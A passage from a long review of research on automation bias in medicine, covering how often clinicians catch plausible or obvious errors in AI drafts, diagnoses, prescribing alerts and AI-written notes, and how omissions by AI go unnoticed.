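- COVID-19 vaccination advice that was out of date
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis that treated the illness as a stomach bug

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. It can kill, but its early symptoms include vomiting and stomach pain, which in most children come from a stomach bug. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, which would have been sensible for many worried parents, but this child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis. Five of the 20 doctors dealt with the problem.

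In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of two thirds of the erroneous AI drafts. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. They missed at least 65% of the errors, so some of them must have edited a draft without fixing its error. Counting edits as evidence of checking would therefore overstate how often these doctors caught errors.

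Some of the four errors were easier to see than others. A doctor could spot the misspelled drug by reading the draft closely, so it is near the absurd end of the range. The vaccine advice had once been correct, so a doctor had to know that the guidance had changed to catch the error. For the clot and the ketoacidosis, the evidence was in the patient's message, and the draft read well to a doctor who skimmed or skipped the message. Doctors missed all four errors at similar rates, which suggests that many of them were not reading closely enough for the difference in difficulty to matter. This evidence is only tentative, because there were 20 doctors and one example of each kind of error.

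Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. They also mention overwork, since doctors with full inboxes want to clear them quickly.

The simulation had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it cannot show how many doctors would have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without the draft. Even if some would have, their failure to correct the draft is still evidence against relying on doctors' review as a safeguard.

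### Explanations for good and bad advice

Doctors may accept wrong advice because they can't see what it is based on, in which case an explanation should help. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested whether it does in a trial that JAMA published in December 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient's lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. Each clinician saw nine cases, and McKnight's Senior Living reports that two of them came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own.

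Three other cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and three more with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One bias was to rate pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Pneumonia is common at that age, so the prediction would rarely look strange, even when the patient was actually short of breath because of heart failure.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. The ordinary model raised it by about three percentage points, while the biased model lowered it to 61.7%. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map explaining each prediction by highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray behind it. A heat map can expose a biased model if it highlights something unrelated to the disease. But clinicians who saw the heat maps scored only 63.9% with the biased model, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic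 accuracy*. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues added that the time pressure of ordinary practice would probably make such errors worse. However, the written cases may have made errors harder to catch than they are in practice, because a doctor who doubted the AI could not examine the patient or order another test to settle the question.

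The trial tested only heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the model and leave the clinician to work out whether that makes sense. LLMs give their explanations in sentences, and a well-written argument for the wrong answer may do more harm than no argument.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested how LLM explanations affected the accuracy of 111 medical students. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group worked without an LLM, another received accurate explanations and a third received authoritative but flawed ones. The flawed explanations made students significantly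 less accurate than those who had no help, and the accurate explanations brought no significant improvement.

The students who read misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. This would matter on a ward, where a doctor who feels unsure can ask someone senior, as some did in the intensive care simulation. A junior doctor who has read a persuasive explanation may see no reason to ask.

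These students had not yet started clinical training, so they had little knowledge for judging a confident explanation, and because they were answering exam questions, they had no patient to go back to and check. The result is better evidence about learners than about practising doctors. It is relevant to AI's advisory role mainly because hospitals give junior staff the same software as everyone else.

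### Doctors trained to question AI

Training clinicians to use AI is the other obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025; published in NEJM AI in 2026) is a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on LLMs. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

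Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half saw ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. NEJM Clinician describes the inserted errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

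The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points.

The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring system that gives points for each plausible diagnosis, for the findings that support or oppose it, and for sensible next steps. A physician who accepted the planted error could still earn points for the rest of her answer, so neither score measures how often physicians caught the error.

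The averages also cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so they understate the effect of wrong advice. If the physicians in the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on the cases with sound advice, they must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed cases, for both diagnostic reasoning and the top diagnosis. The physicians who never opened ChatGPT were presumably unaffected. If they made up 30% of the group and scored 90.5% on the top diagnosis, those who did consult it would have averaged only about 49% on the flawed cases. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that flawed advice lowered scores on those cases by far more than the 12-point gap between the groups.

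So 20 hours of training did not protect these physicians. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show whether it did because there was no untrained group for comparison. Finding out would take a different kind of trial, such as the one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to test a measure against the bias.

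A general course on LLMs may also have been the wrong kind of training. It can teach a doctor that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but she needs medical knowledge to see that a diagnosis doesn't fit her patient. In the wound experiment, participants with a certificate in wound care accepted 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without one. The certified participants had chosen to take that course, though, so they may already have been more careful or more interested in wounds.

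### The results side by side

The accuracy figures below show how much worse people did with wrong advice than in a comparison condition, which differs from study to study.

| Study and participants | Wrong advice caught | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | at least 20% | 79.7% (right advice) | 19.8% |
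| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | at least 25% | 81.3% (right advice) | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | at least 46% | 82.3% (right advice) | 45.5% |
| Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors | about 33% | no comparison | no comparison |
| Kücking and colleagues, physicians and nurses | about 61% | odds of a correct answer ten times as high (right advice) | see left |
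| Jabbour and colleagues, no explanations | not measured | 73.0% (no AI) | 61.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, with explanations | not measured | 73.0% (no AI) | 63.9% |
| Qazi and colleagues, AI-trained physicians | not measured | 84.9% (error-free advice) | 73.3% (half the cases had sound advice) |
| Teng and colleagues, medical students | not measured | higher (no explanations) | lower |

Much of the difference between the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists and the 11-point drop in Jabbour's trial comes from what each drop was measured against. Jabbour and colleagues used clinicians working alone as the baseline, so their 11 points are a fair estimate of the harm the biased model did. The radiologists' 60 points include the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice.

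### Simulated and outdated AI

Most of these experiments are poor evidence of what AI can do now, and the number of errors in them is not an estimate of how often a current system errs. Dratsch and colleagues did not use an AI. The biased models in Jabbour's trial were faulty by design, and ChatGPT-4o is several generations behind the systems that doctors can use in late 2026.

The results about people are less dated, because in most of these studies the researchers decided which advice would be wrong. A radiologist who sees a false category 4 has the same image and the same work to do whether a program or a researcher chose the number. Her chance of catching the error depends on what she knows, how carefully she looks and how much she trusts the source. A better AI does not make her better at reading the image, though it may well change how much she trusts its advice.

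The share of wrong advice was also unrealistically high, at 22% of the draft messages, 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and half of the recommendations in the wound experiment. This is one reason *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, though it rates the experiment's internal validity as strong. Participants who see so many errors have more chances to become suspicious than doctors whose software is nearly always right. If the participants did become more suspicious, catch rates in real clinics could be lower than in the experiments.

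But real clinics also give doctors reasons to be more careful. No patient could come to harm in any of the six main experiments, and no participant had to answer for a bad decision. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, and doctors are accountable for the prescriptions they sign. They can also repeat a test, phone the patient or wait an hour to see what happens, which the participants could not do. Even so, the clinicians in African primary care, who were treating real patients, did not act on 42% of the harmful advice, which is within the range of these experiments.

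## What do studies show when obvious and subtle errors are compared directly?

People usually catch more of the obvious errors than the subtle ones when the same task contains both. Few researchers have compared the two directly, and none of them held everything else constant.

The gap between the 83% of extreme doses that intensive care doctors stopped and the 20% of false mammogram categories that inexperienced radiologists corrected is weak evidence about plausibility, because the two experiments differed in other ways. The doctors had examined a patient and chosen a dose before they saw the AI's, while the radiologists had a suggested category for every image. The doctors also had only to accept or reject a dose, whereas the radiologists had to pick the right category out of several. Errors were about equally common in the two experiments, but the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions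 in a row and the doctors only one. Experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as inexperienced ones, so the choice of participants could account for a good part of the gap.

### Discharge documents in a children's emergency department

The closest thing to a direct comparison in real clinical work is a randomised trial posted as a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026 and summarised in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The researchers assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to one of two groups. In one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from templates, as usual. In the other, an LLM running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a clinician edited and signed. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

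The trial mainly tested whether families would understand the documents better, and they did not. The researchers also found that the model had added 22 statements with no basis in the child's chart and expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly. Clinicians removed 18 of the added statements but corrected only six of the abbreviations.

| Error in the draft | Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
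|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 | 82% | 61% to 93% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

The difference is 55 percentage points, with an interval from about 25 to 72, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the errors were independent. If the model expanded the same shorthand wrongly in five documents, or if one doctor signed several of them, the 22 errors provide less evidence than 22 unrelated ones would.

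Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained. As with the draft replies to patients, edits were poor evidence that clinicians had checked the text. Yesil concludes that hospitals should instead compare the model's drafts with the signed records.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the assessors rated as seriously consequential. This is somewhat reassuring, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of such discrepancies with AI assistance could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also took place in a single department.

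### Why error type is not plausibility

Yesil interprets the result as doctors removing obvious fabrications but skimming past plausible mistakes, which may well be right. A doctor who has just treated a child is likely to notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably easier to miss, because it puts a real medical term where she expects one.

But the counts group errors by type, and errors of either type can be absurd or plausible. Suppose a model expanded "RTA" as renal tubular acidosis, a kidney disorder, in the notes of a child hit by a car. That would be absurd, because "RTA" also stands for road traffic accident. Now suppose it made an unsupported addition such as "parents advised to return if the fever comes back". That would look normal, because doctors say this to nearly everyone. If the model's errors had been like these, the additions would have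 been the plausible ones.

The two types of error differ in more than plausibility. An added sentence takes up more space than two or three changed words. A doctor who knows what the shorthand meant may read her own meaning into the expansion, much as writers miss their own typing errors. She may also have noticed some wrong expansions and left them alone because they did no harm, which would fit the absence of serious discrepancies. Any of these could produce 18 catches against six even if plausibility made no difference. Plausibility is confounded with these other possible causes, so the data cannot show which of them produced the gap.

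A study of errors that a model makes by itself can count only the errors that somebody finds. Errors subtle enough to fool the assessors as well as the doctors are missing from the 44, so the true catch rate for subtle errors may be lower than 27%. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, acknowledges that it mainly captured obvious discrepancies. In its example of an error that could be missed, the AI suggests a reasonable-sounding six-month review for a glaucoma patient who does not reliably follow treatment and should come back in three months. Surveys have the same problem. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly describe invented references and facts, probably because those are easy to look up, while flawed reasoning goes unnoticed.

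Subtle errors can be medically simple. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists proofread 100 reports containing 64 errors. One trainee found 39% of the left-right confusions, and another found 28%. An LLM, DeepSeek-R1, found 94%, which suggests that the text usually contained enough information to reveal the mistake. These errors are hard to see because one ordinary word has replaced another. Telling left from right takes no rare knowledge, yet a report that names the wrong side can do great harm. The sample was small, and the trainees were proofreading rather than weighing AI advice, but the result is a reason not to assume that the errors people miss are minor or obscure.

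### Trainees near the limit of their knowledge

Which errors look obvious also depends on what the reviewer knows. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, gave ChatGPT-4o 386 questions from a Chinese examination in general medicine and had senior general practitioners (GPs) review the responses. The GPs found 87 faulty responses: 74 had the wrong answer, and 13 had the right answer with a flawed explanation. The researchers then showed 137 GP trainees at four centres a set of responses, half sound and half faulty. The trainees worked in supervised groups so that they could not look anything up.

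Participants accepted 86% of the sound responses and rejected 26% of the faulty ones. Their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by accepting everything. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguished sound responses from faulty ones, was 0.39.

The hardest subject was professional practice, which consisted of clinical cases. The trainees were worse at telling sound responses from faulty ones there than in the other three subjects, although they applied a stricter standard. They seem to have sensed that the cases were risky without being able to tell which responses to reject.

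The paper also reports ChatGPT-4o's accuracy before and after "human verification", which appears to mean review by the senior GPs, not checking by the trainees. Accuracy was 80.8% before this review and 80.1% after it, but in professional practice it fell from 57.0% to 44.2%. That drop represents 11 of the 86 responses, which apparently passed as correct until an experienced doctor read them closely. So the errors that took the most expertise to find were concentrated in the subject where the trainees were weakest.

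The study's breakdown by type of thinking is less useful. As questions moved from recalling facts to evaluating a case, the trainees' accuracy fell, but their d′, a measure of how well they told right responses from wrong ones, rose. Accuracy may have fallen because ChatGPT-4o was right on only 30% of the evaluation questions. Trainees who accepted most responses on every type of question would score badly where most responses were wrong, even if they were no worse at spotting errors there.

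Like the discharge trial, this study did not vary plausibility alone, because the clinical cases had different questions and different errors from the easier subjects.

### Making the same answer more or less wrong

The cleanest experiment on this point comes from outside medicine. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had an older ChatGPT model write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: a true one, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a glaring fabrication. For instance, where a true answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version gave it as pale violet. The glaring version gave it as neon green and added that space agencies were guarding the secret.

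Each of 419 American adults rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a five-point scale. Nobody saw two versions of the same answer, but every question appeared in all three versions across the group. Differences in topic therefore cannot explain the results, though they could in the GP study.

Participants rated 53% of the glaring fabrications as inaccurate, but only 29% of the subtle ones. Choosing ratings at random would have caught 40%, because two of the five options counted as a catch. Half of the participants saw a warning that answers might be wrong. The gap was about the same with the warning (57% of glaring fabrications and 32% of subtle ones) as without it (48% and 25%).

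Both kinds of fabrication have the same true answers as their comparison, so the false rejection rate cancels out of the difference in d′:

difference in d′ = z(0.53) − z(0.29) ≈ 0.07 + 0.57 = 0.64

The gap is therefore in people's ability to tell true answers from false ones, not in their willingness to call an answer wrong. The catch rates also hide the fact that people found subtle fabrications less convincing than true answers, though not unconvincing enough to call them wrong. True answers had an average rating of 3.99, subtle fabrications 3.21 and glaring ones 2.43, which puts the subtle fabrications midway between the other two.

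The glaring versions were less plausible, but they also contained more false material and had a more sensational tone. The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and two thirds of what they read was false. A doctor reviewing advice in her own field knows more and has more reason to care. Still, Nahar and colleagues changed the error while keeping the question the same, which the clinical studies did not do.

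*Warning people about the risk of AI error* varied how hard the images were to classify. Participants judged whether each image had more dark or light cells, and the majority ranged from 80% in clear cases to 60% in close ones. The AI gave wrong advice on the samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. People who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those, compared with 5% of the samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells, which were just as close but came with right advice. They made almost no mistakes on the clear samples, but the AI's advice on those was right. Without wrong advice on clear samples, the study can't show whether people catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones.

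By contrast, staff at the Allegheny County hotline caught large errors about as often as small ones when making real decisions. The fault in the hotline's scoring tool produced errors of many sizes. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the reports that the tool should have marked for mandatory investigation and grouped them by the score that staff saw. Staff investigated about the same share of each group, even when the score was more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale. If people caught errors by noticing that a score looked odd, they should have caught the large ones more often.

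Staff could also draw on the call and the family's records, which probably explains why the size of the score's error made little difference to them. The result is encouraging for people who can form their own view of a case, but large errors were uncommon, and a risk score has no obviously correct value to compare a wrong one against.

Few studies compare obvious and subtle errors directly, and most research on AI advice cannot provide that comparison. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, the 2026 review, counts thirteen studies that analysed their results by whether the advice was correct. That split alone does not distinguish a twelvefold overdose from a reasonable misdiagnosis.

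### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would keep the case, the wrong advice and the possible harm the same, and vary only how easily a doctor could see the mistake. Suppose the AI recommends penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. In one version of the notes, the allergy is on the first line. In another, it is in an old clinic letter. In a third, the letter mentions only that the patient's throat swelled after they took Augmentin, and the doctor has to know that this brand contains a penicillin. A fourth version, in which the patient has no allergy and penicillin is the right choice, would measure how often doctors reject correct advice.

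Researchers would also need a measure of plausibility that does not depend on their opinion. They could ask a panel of experts to rate each error, but experts may not agree. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites work in which evaluators agreed only moderately on what type of error an LLM had made and how risky it was. A better measure might be how often doctors make the same mistake without AI.

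Studies need a comparison group that works without advice, because people may make the same error on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 57% of cases. Among doctors who never saw the AI's suggestion, 40% gave that diagnosis, and the difference could have been due to chance.

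Comparing how often people reject different kinds of AI error can be misleading without knowing how often they make the same errors unaided. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tested two kinds of error on chest X-rays. Radiologists rejected the AI's result only 14% to 20% of the time when it wrongly reported an abnormality, and 67% to 79% of the time when it wrongly reported none. But the same radiologists, reading without AI, had raised a false alarm on 51% of the normal images and missed only 3% of the abnormal ones. Compared with those rates, the AI's false alarms added about 29 to 35 percentage points of error and its wrong all-clears about 18 to 30, a much smaller difference than the one in rejection rates.

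Errors would also have to be rare, because seeing them changes how people treat an AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 adults an AI tool that failed at one, three or five of ten diagram tasks, then let them bid for the chance to use it. Average bids fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21 as the failures mounted. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. Leaving out only the embarrassing errors would therefore probably not stop participants from growing warier. (The participants were told which diagrams had failed. A doctor who misses a plausible error usually gets no such notice, so her trust stays where it was.)

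The experiment also needs more doctors when errors are rare. To distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, researchers need roughly 80 wrong recommendations at each level of plausibility, or about 330 for four levels. If each doctor reviews 40 cases and half of the advice is wrong, 17 doctors are enough. If only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the experiment needs about 165 doctors, and more once the analysis accounts for the similarity between decisions by the same doctor.

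To show that people recognise errors better in one condition than another, a study has to report how often they reject good advice as well as how often they catch bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four conditions in which people received AI advice. Participants in one condition overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the right advice, while those in another overrode 35% and 23%. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish wrong advice from right, of about 0.3 in the first condition and 0.4 in the second. The participants who caught more errors were therefore, if anything, slightly worse at recognising them.

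If doctors in the penicillin experiment caught a smaller share of errors as the allergy became harder to find, but kept rejecting the same share of good advice, then the drop would be due to the errors' plausibility. If catch rates stayed level, as they did at the hotline, that would suggest that doctors were reading the notes themselves and finding the allergy wherever it was.

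## Who notices when the AI fails to raise a problem?

If an AI recommends penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, the doctor sees a drug name she can question. But if she chooses penicillin herself and the prescribing software fails to warn her about the allergy, her screen looks the same as it does for a safe prescription. There is no advice that could seem implausible, so she will find the allergy only if she checks for it as she would have without the software.

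Omissions are the hardest failures to catch. At most, we can reasonably expect a user to notice as much as she would have noticed alone. If people miss more problems when the software fails to alert them than when they have no software, the software has made them worse at finding problems themselves.

### Prescribing without a warning

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, made this comparison with 120 students in the final two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student worked through nine scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students could look up any medicine in a standard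 drug reference.

In three scenarios, the software correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. In another three, it gave no warning about the unsafe medicine but raised a false alarm about a safe one. The remaining three had no checking software, and the students knew this. The researchers told them to always check the drug reference because the alerts, though highly accurate, were occasionally wrong.

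| Software | Unsafe medicine missed | Safe medicine wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| No alert for the unsafe medicine, false alarm for a safe one | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced the total number of prescribing errors of all kinds by 58.8%, and faulty alerts increased it by 86.6%. The second figure is somewhat inflated because Lyell and colleagues excluded some scenarios in which a planned interruption never happened, and they excluded more from the condition without software than from the one with faulty alerts. The increase in errors per scenario was closer to 70%.

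The paper also reports that students missed 28.7% more unsafe medicines with the faulty software than with none. That figure is a difference in percentage points, since they missed 77.8% with the software and 49.1% without it. The relative increase was about 58%.

With the faulty software, omission errors were 13.5 percentage points more common than commission errors, which here meant leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alarm. The difference was statistically significant only in the short scenarios with an interruption. False alarms changed the students' behaviour about twice as much as missing alerts did, raising the share of safe medicines left out by 57 points. Omission errors were still more common because students working alone already missed half of the unsafe medicines.

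The experiment's main weakness is that every missing alert came with a false alarm about another medicine. A student who had just dealt with an alert may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. The 28.7 points therefore measure the combined effect of both failures, and software that showed no alerts might have misled fewer students. The participants also had little experience of prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Experienced doctors would probably miss fewer errors unaided, but the experiment can't show whether a missing alert would affect them less.

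### Cancers without a mark

Breast screening produced similar evidence more than a decade earlier. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the reader to check again. Readers were supposed to examine the films without help before looking at the marks. If they had always done so and kept to their first impression, a missing mark would have made no difference.

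Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, had 20 film readers use CAD to assess mammograms from 60 women, half of whom had cancer. The researchers chose many cancers that the software had missed. Nine had no marks, and 11 had marks only in the wrong place. A separate group of 19 readers later assessed the same mammograms without CAD.

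For the nine cancers without marks, readers recalled the woman for further tests 21% of the time with CAD and 46% of the time without it. For cancers with marks in the wrong place, they did so 53% of the time with CAD and 66% without. Some of the cancers were probably invisible, since experienced readers could not see them even when told where to look. After Alberdi and colleagues removed six of these, the recall rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with CAD and 54% without.

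Readers with CAD were also better at clearing healthy women whose mammograms had no marks (94% against 88%), so when the software marked nothing, they recalled fewer women both with and without cancer. For the visible cancers, these rates give a d′, a measure of how well readers told cancers from healthy tissue, of about 1.1 with CAD and 1.3 without. Most of the difference between the groups therefore arose because readers with CAD were more willing to clear unmarked mammograms. This fits one of Alberdi and colleagues' explanations, that some readers saw an ambiguous sign but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Other readers may have searched less carefully.

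The researchers recruited the second group after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers without CAD also found more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (90% against 81%). That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests they may have been better readers, or more inclined to recall patients, from the start.

A reader can reasonably take some comfort from an unmarked mammogram. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and the software leaves one of the cancers and 300 of the healthy mammograms unmarked. A woman's chance of having cancer is 1 in 100 before the reader sees the software's output, and about 1 in 300 if her mammogram has no marks. The danger is that the reader gives the missing marks the same weight on a difficult mammogram, where the software is much less reliable.

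Computer-aided detection (CAD) was weakest on difficult cases, where a second opinion would have been most useful. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers assessed 180 mammograms both with and without CAD. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 that readers most often missed.

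The original trial had found no significant effect of CAD on average, but Povyakalo and colleagues found opposite effects within that average. The six readers who were best at separating cancers from healthy cases recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult cancers when they used CAD. The other 44 recalled 1.6 points more of the easier cancers. But the researchers chose these groups after looking at the results, and one had only six readers. They also found no significant effect on the cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly, taken together, so the trial does not confirm that missing marks caused the drop in recalls.

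CAD software from that period is now obsolete, but researchers at the University of Nottingham found a similar effect with a newer commercial AI product.

### When the AI withholds its advice

An AI could avoid giving plausible wrong advice by withholding advice when it is likely to be wrong, which engineers call selective prediction. This is meant to leave the clinician deciding as she would without AI, and simulations usually assume that it does.

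*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. As in Jabbour's 2023 trial of biased models, the clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. This time they decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

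Each participant did three cases alone and then six with AI. Half of the AI cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. One randomly chosen group saw these predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, along with the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. In practice, an AI would have to estimate when it was likely to be wrong, so it would probably choose less well which predictions to withhold.

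The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | Needed treatment left out (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

When the wrong predictions were withheld, clinicians gave unneeded treatment only as often as they did without AI. But they left out needed treatment just as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they worked alone. Their overall accuracy was also seven points lower than without AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

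Suppose the screen rates heart failure as likely and the lung disease as unlikely, and displays the deferral message for pneumonia. A clinician may assume the AI would have reported any sign of pneumonia, and so not prescribe antibiotics. To prevent this misreading, Jabbour and colleagues required clinicians in this group to confirm, before the AI cases began, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers. Some may have ticked the right answer and still taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent.

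The researchers also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew clinicians' attention to those diagnoses. Once heart failure seems to explain the breathlessness, a clinician may not look for a second cause. Overconfidence is a less likely explanation, because clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions.

The increase in missed treatment came mainly from clinicians who had never used decision support software in practice. Their false negative rate rose from 30% to 43%, while experienced users' rate rose from 35% to 37%. Experience may have taught users what a missing prediction means, but the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the later errors.

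### What AI-written notes leave out

With the deferral message, the clinician at least knows that something is missing. But a note written by an LLM may omit a symptom and still read as complete. To restore the symptom, the clinician has to remember it from the consultation or look for it in the record.

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note. In *For the record*, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) review 57 studies of AI-assisted documentation and report that most of the errors are omissions. They cite an omission rate of 3.45% of transcript sentences and a rate of invented content of 1.47% of note sentences. If left uncorrected, 44% of the invented content could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Multiplying these figures gives a serious error in about 0.6% of sentences for each type. However, a transcript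 usually has more sentences than the note, so serious omissions may be more numerous.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this rate is weak evidence about current systems. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), the most common omissions are patients' social and psychological circumstances, normal findings, and symptoms that patients report.

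Clinicians notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians who gave feedback on AI summaries of patients' records reported missing information more often than invented information. However, they could report only the omissions they noticed.

Clinicians also restore some of the details that AI drafts omit. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians and counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. Clinicians added details such as a drug's dose, who the patient lived with or an earlier visit to a kidney specialist. Some clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) also described the effort of restoring missing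 details. But Guo and colleagues did not compare the signed notes with what patients had said, so they could not count the omissions that remained. Their sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from a hospital in Seoul, comes closer to measuring this. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then took an hour's break and did the same cases again by editing an LLM's drafts. An audit of the drafts found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, much as clinicians in the paediatric discharge trial removed most of the unsupported additions.

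Song and colleagues do not report how many of the omissions the physicians corrected, but the study's quality ratings suggest that physicians mostly did not add missing material. Evaluators who did not know how each note had been written rated the unedited drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness on average, and the edited versions 4.23. The physicians made the notes more concise. They spent a median of 32 seconds on each, which left little time to search the record for anything the draft had omitted.

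### Would people have missed the same things anyway?

Physicians writing notes without the AI often left out the same things it did, so it may be unfair to blame the AI for these omissions. Song and colleagues checked 36 handwritten physician notes for the six cases where the LLM had left something out, and 21 of them omitted the same item. They conclude that the missing items were probably not critical to safety, although busy physicians can forget important things too.

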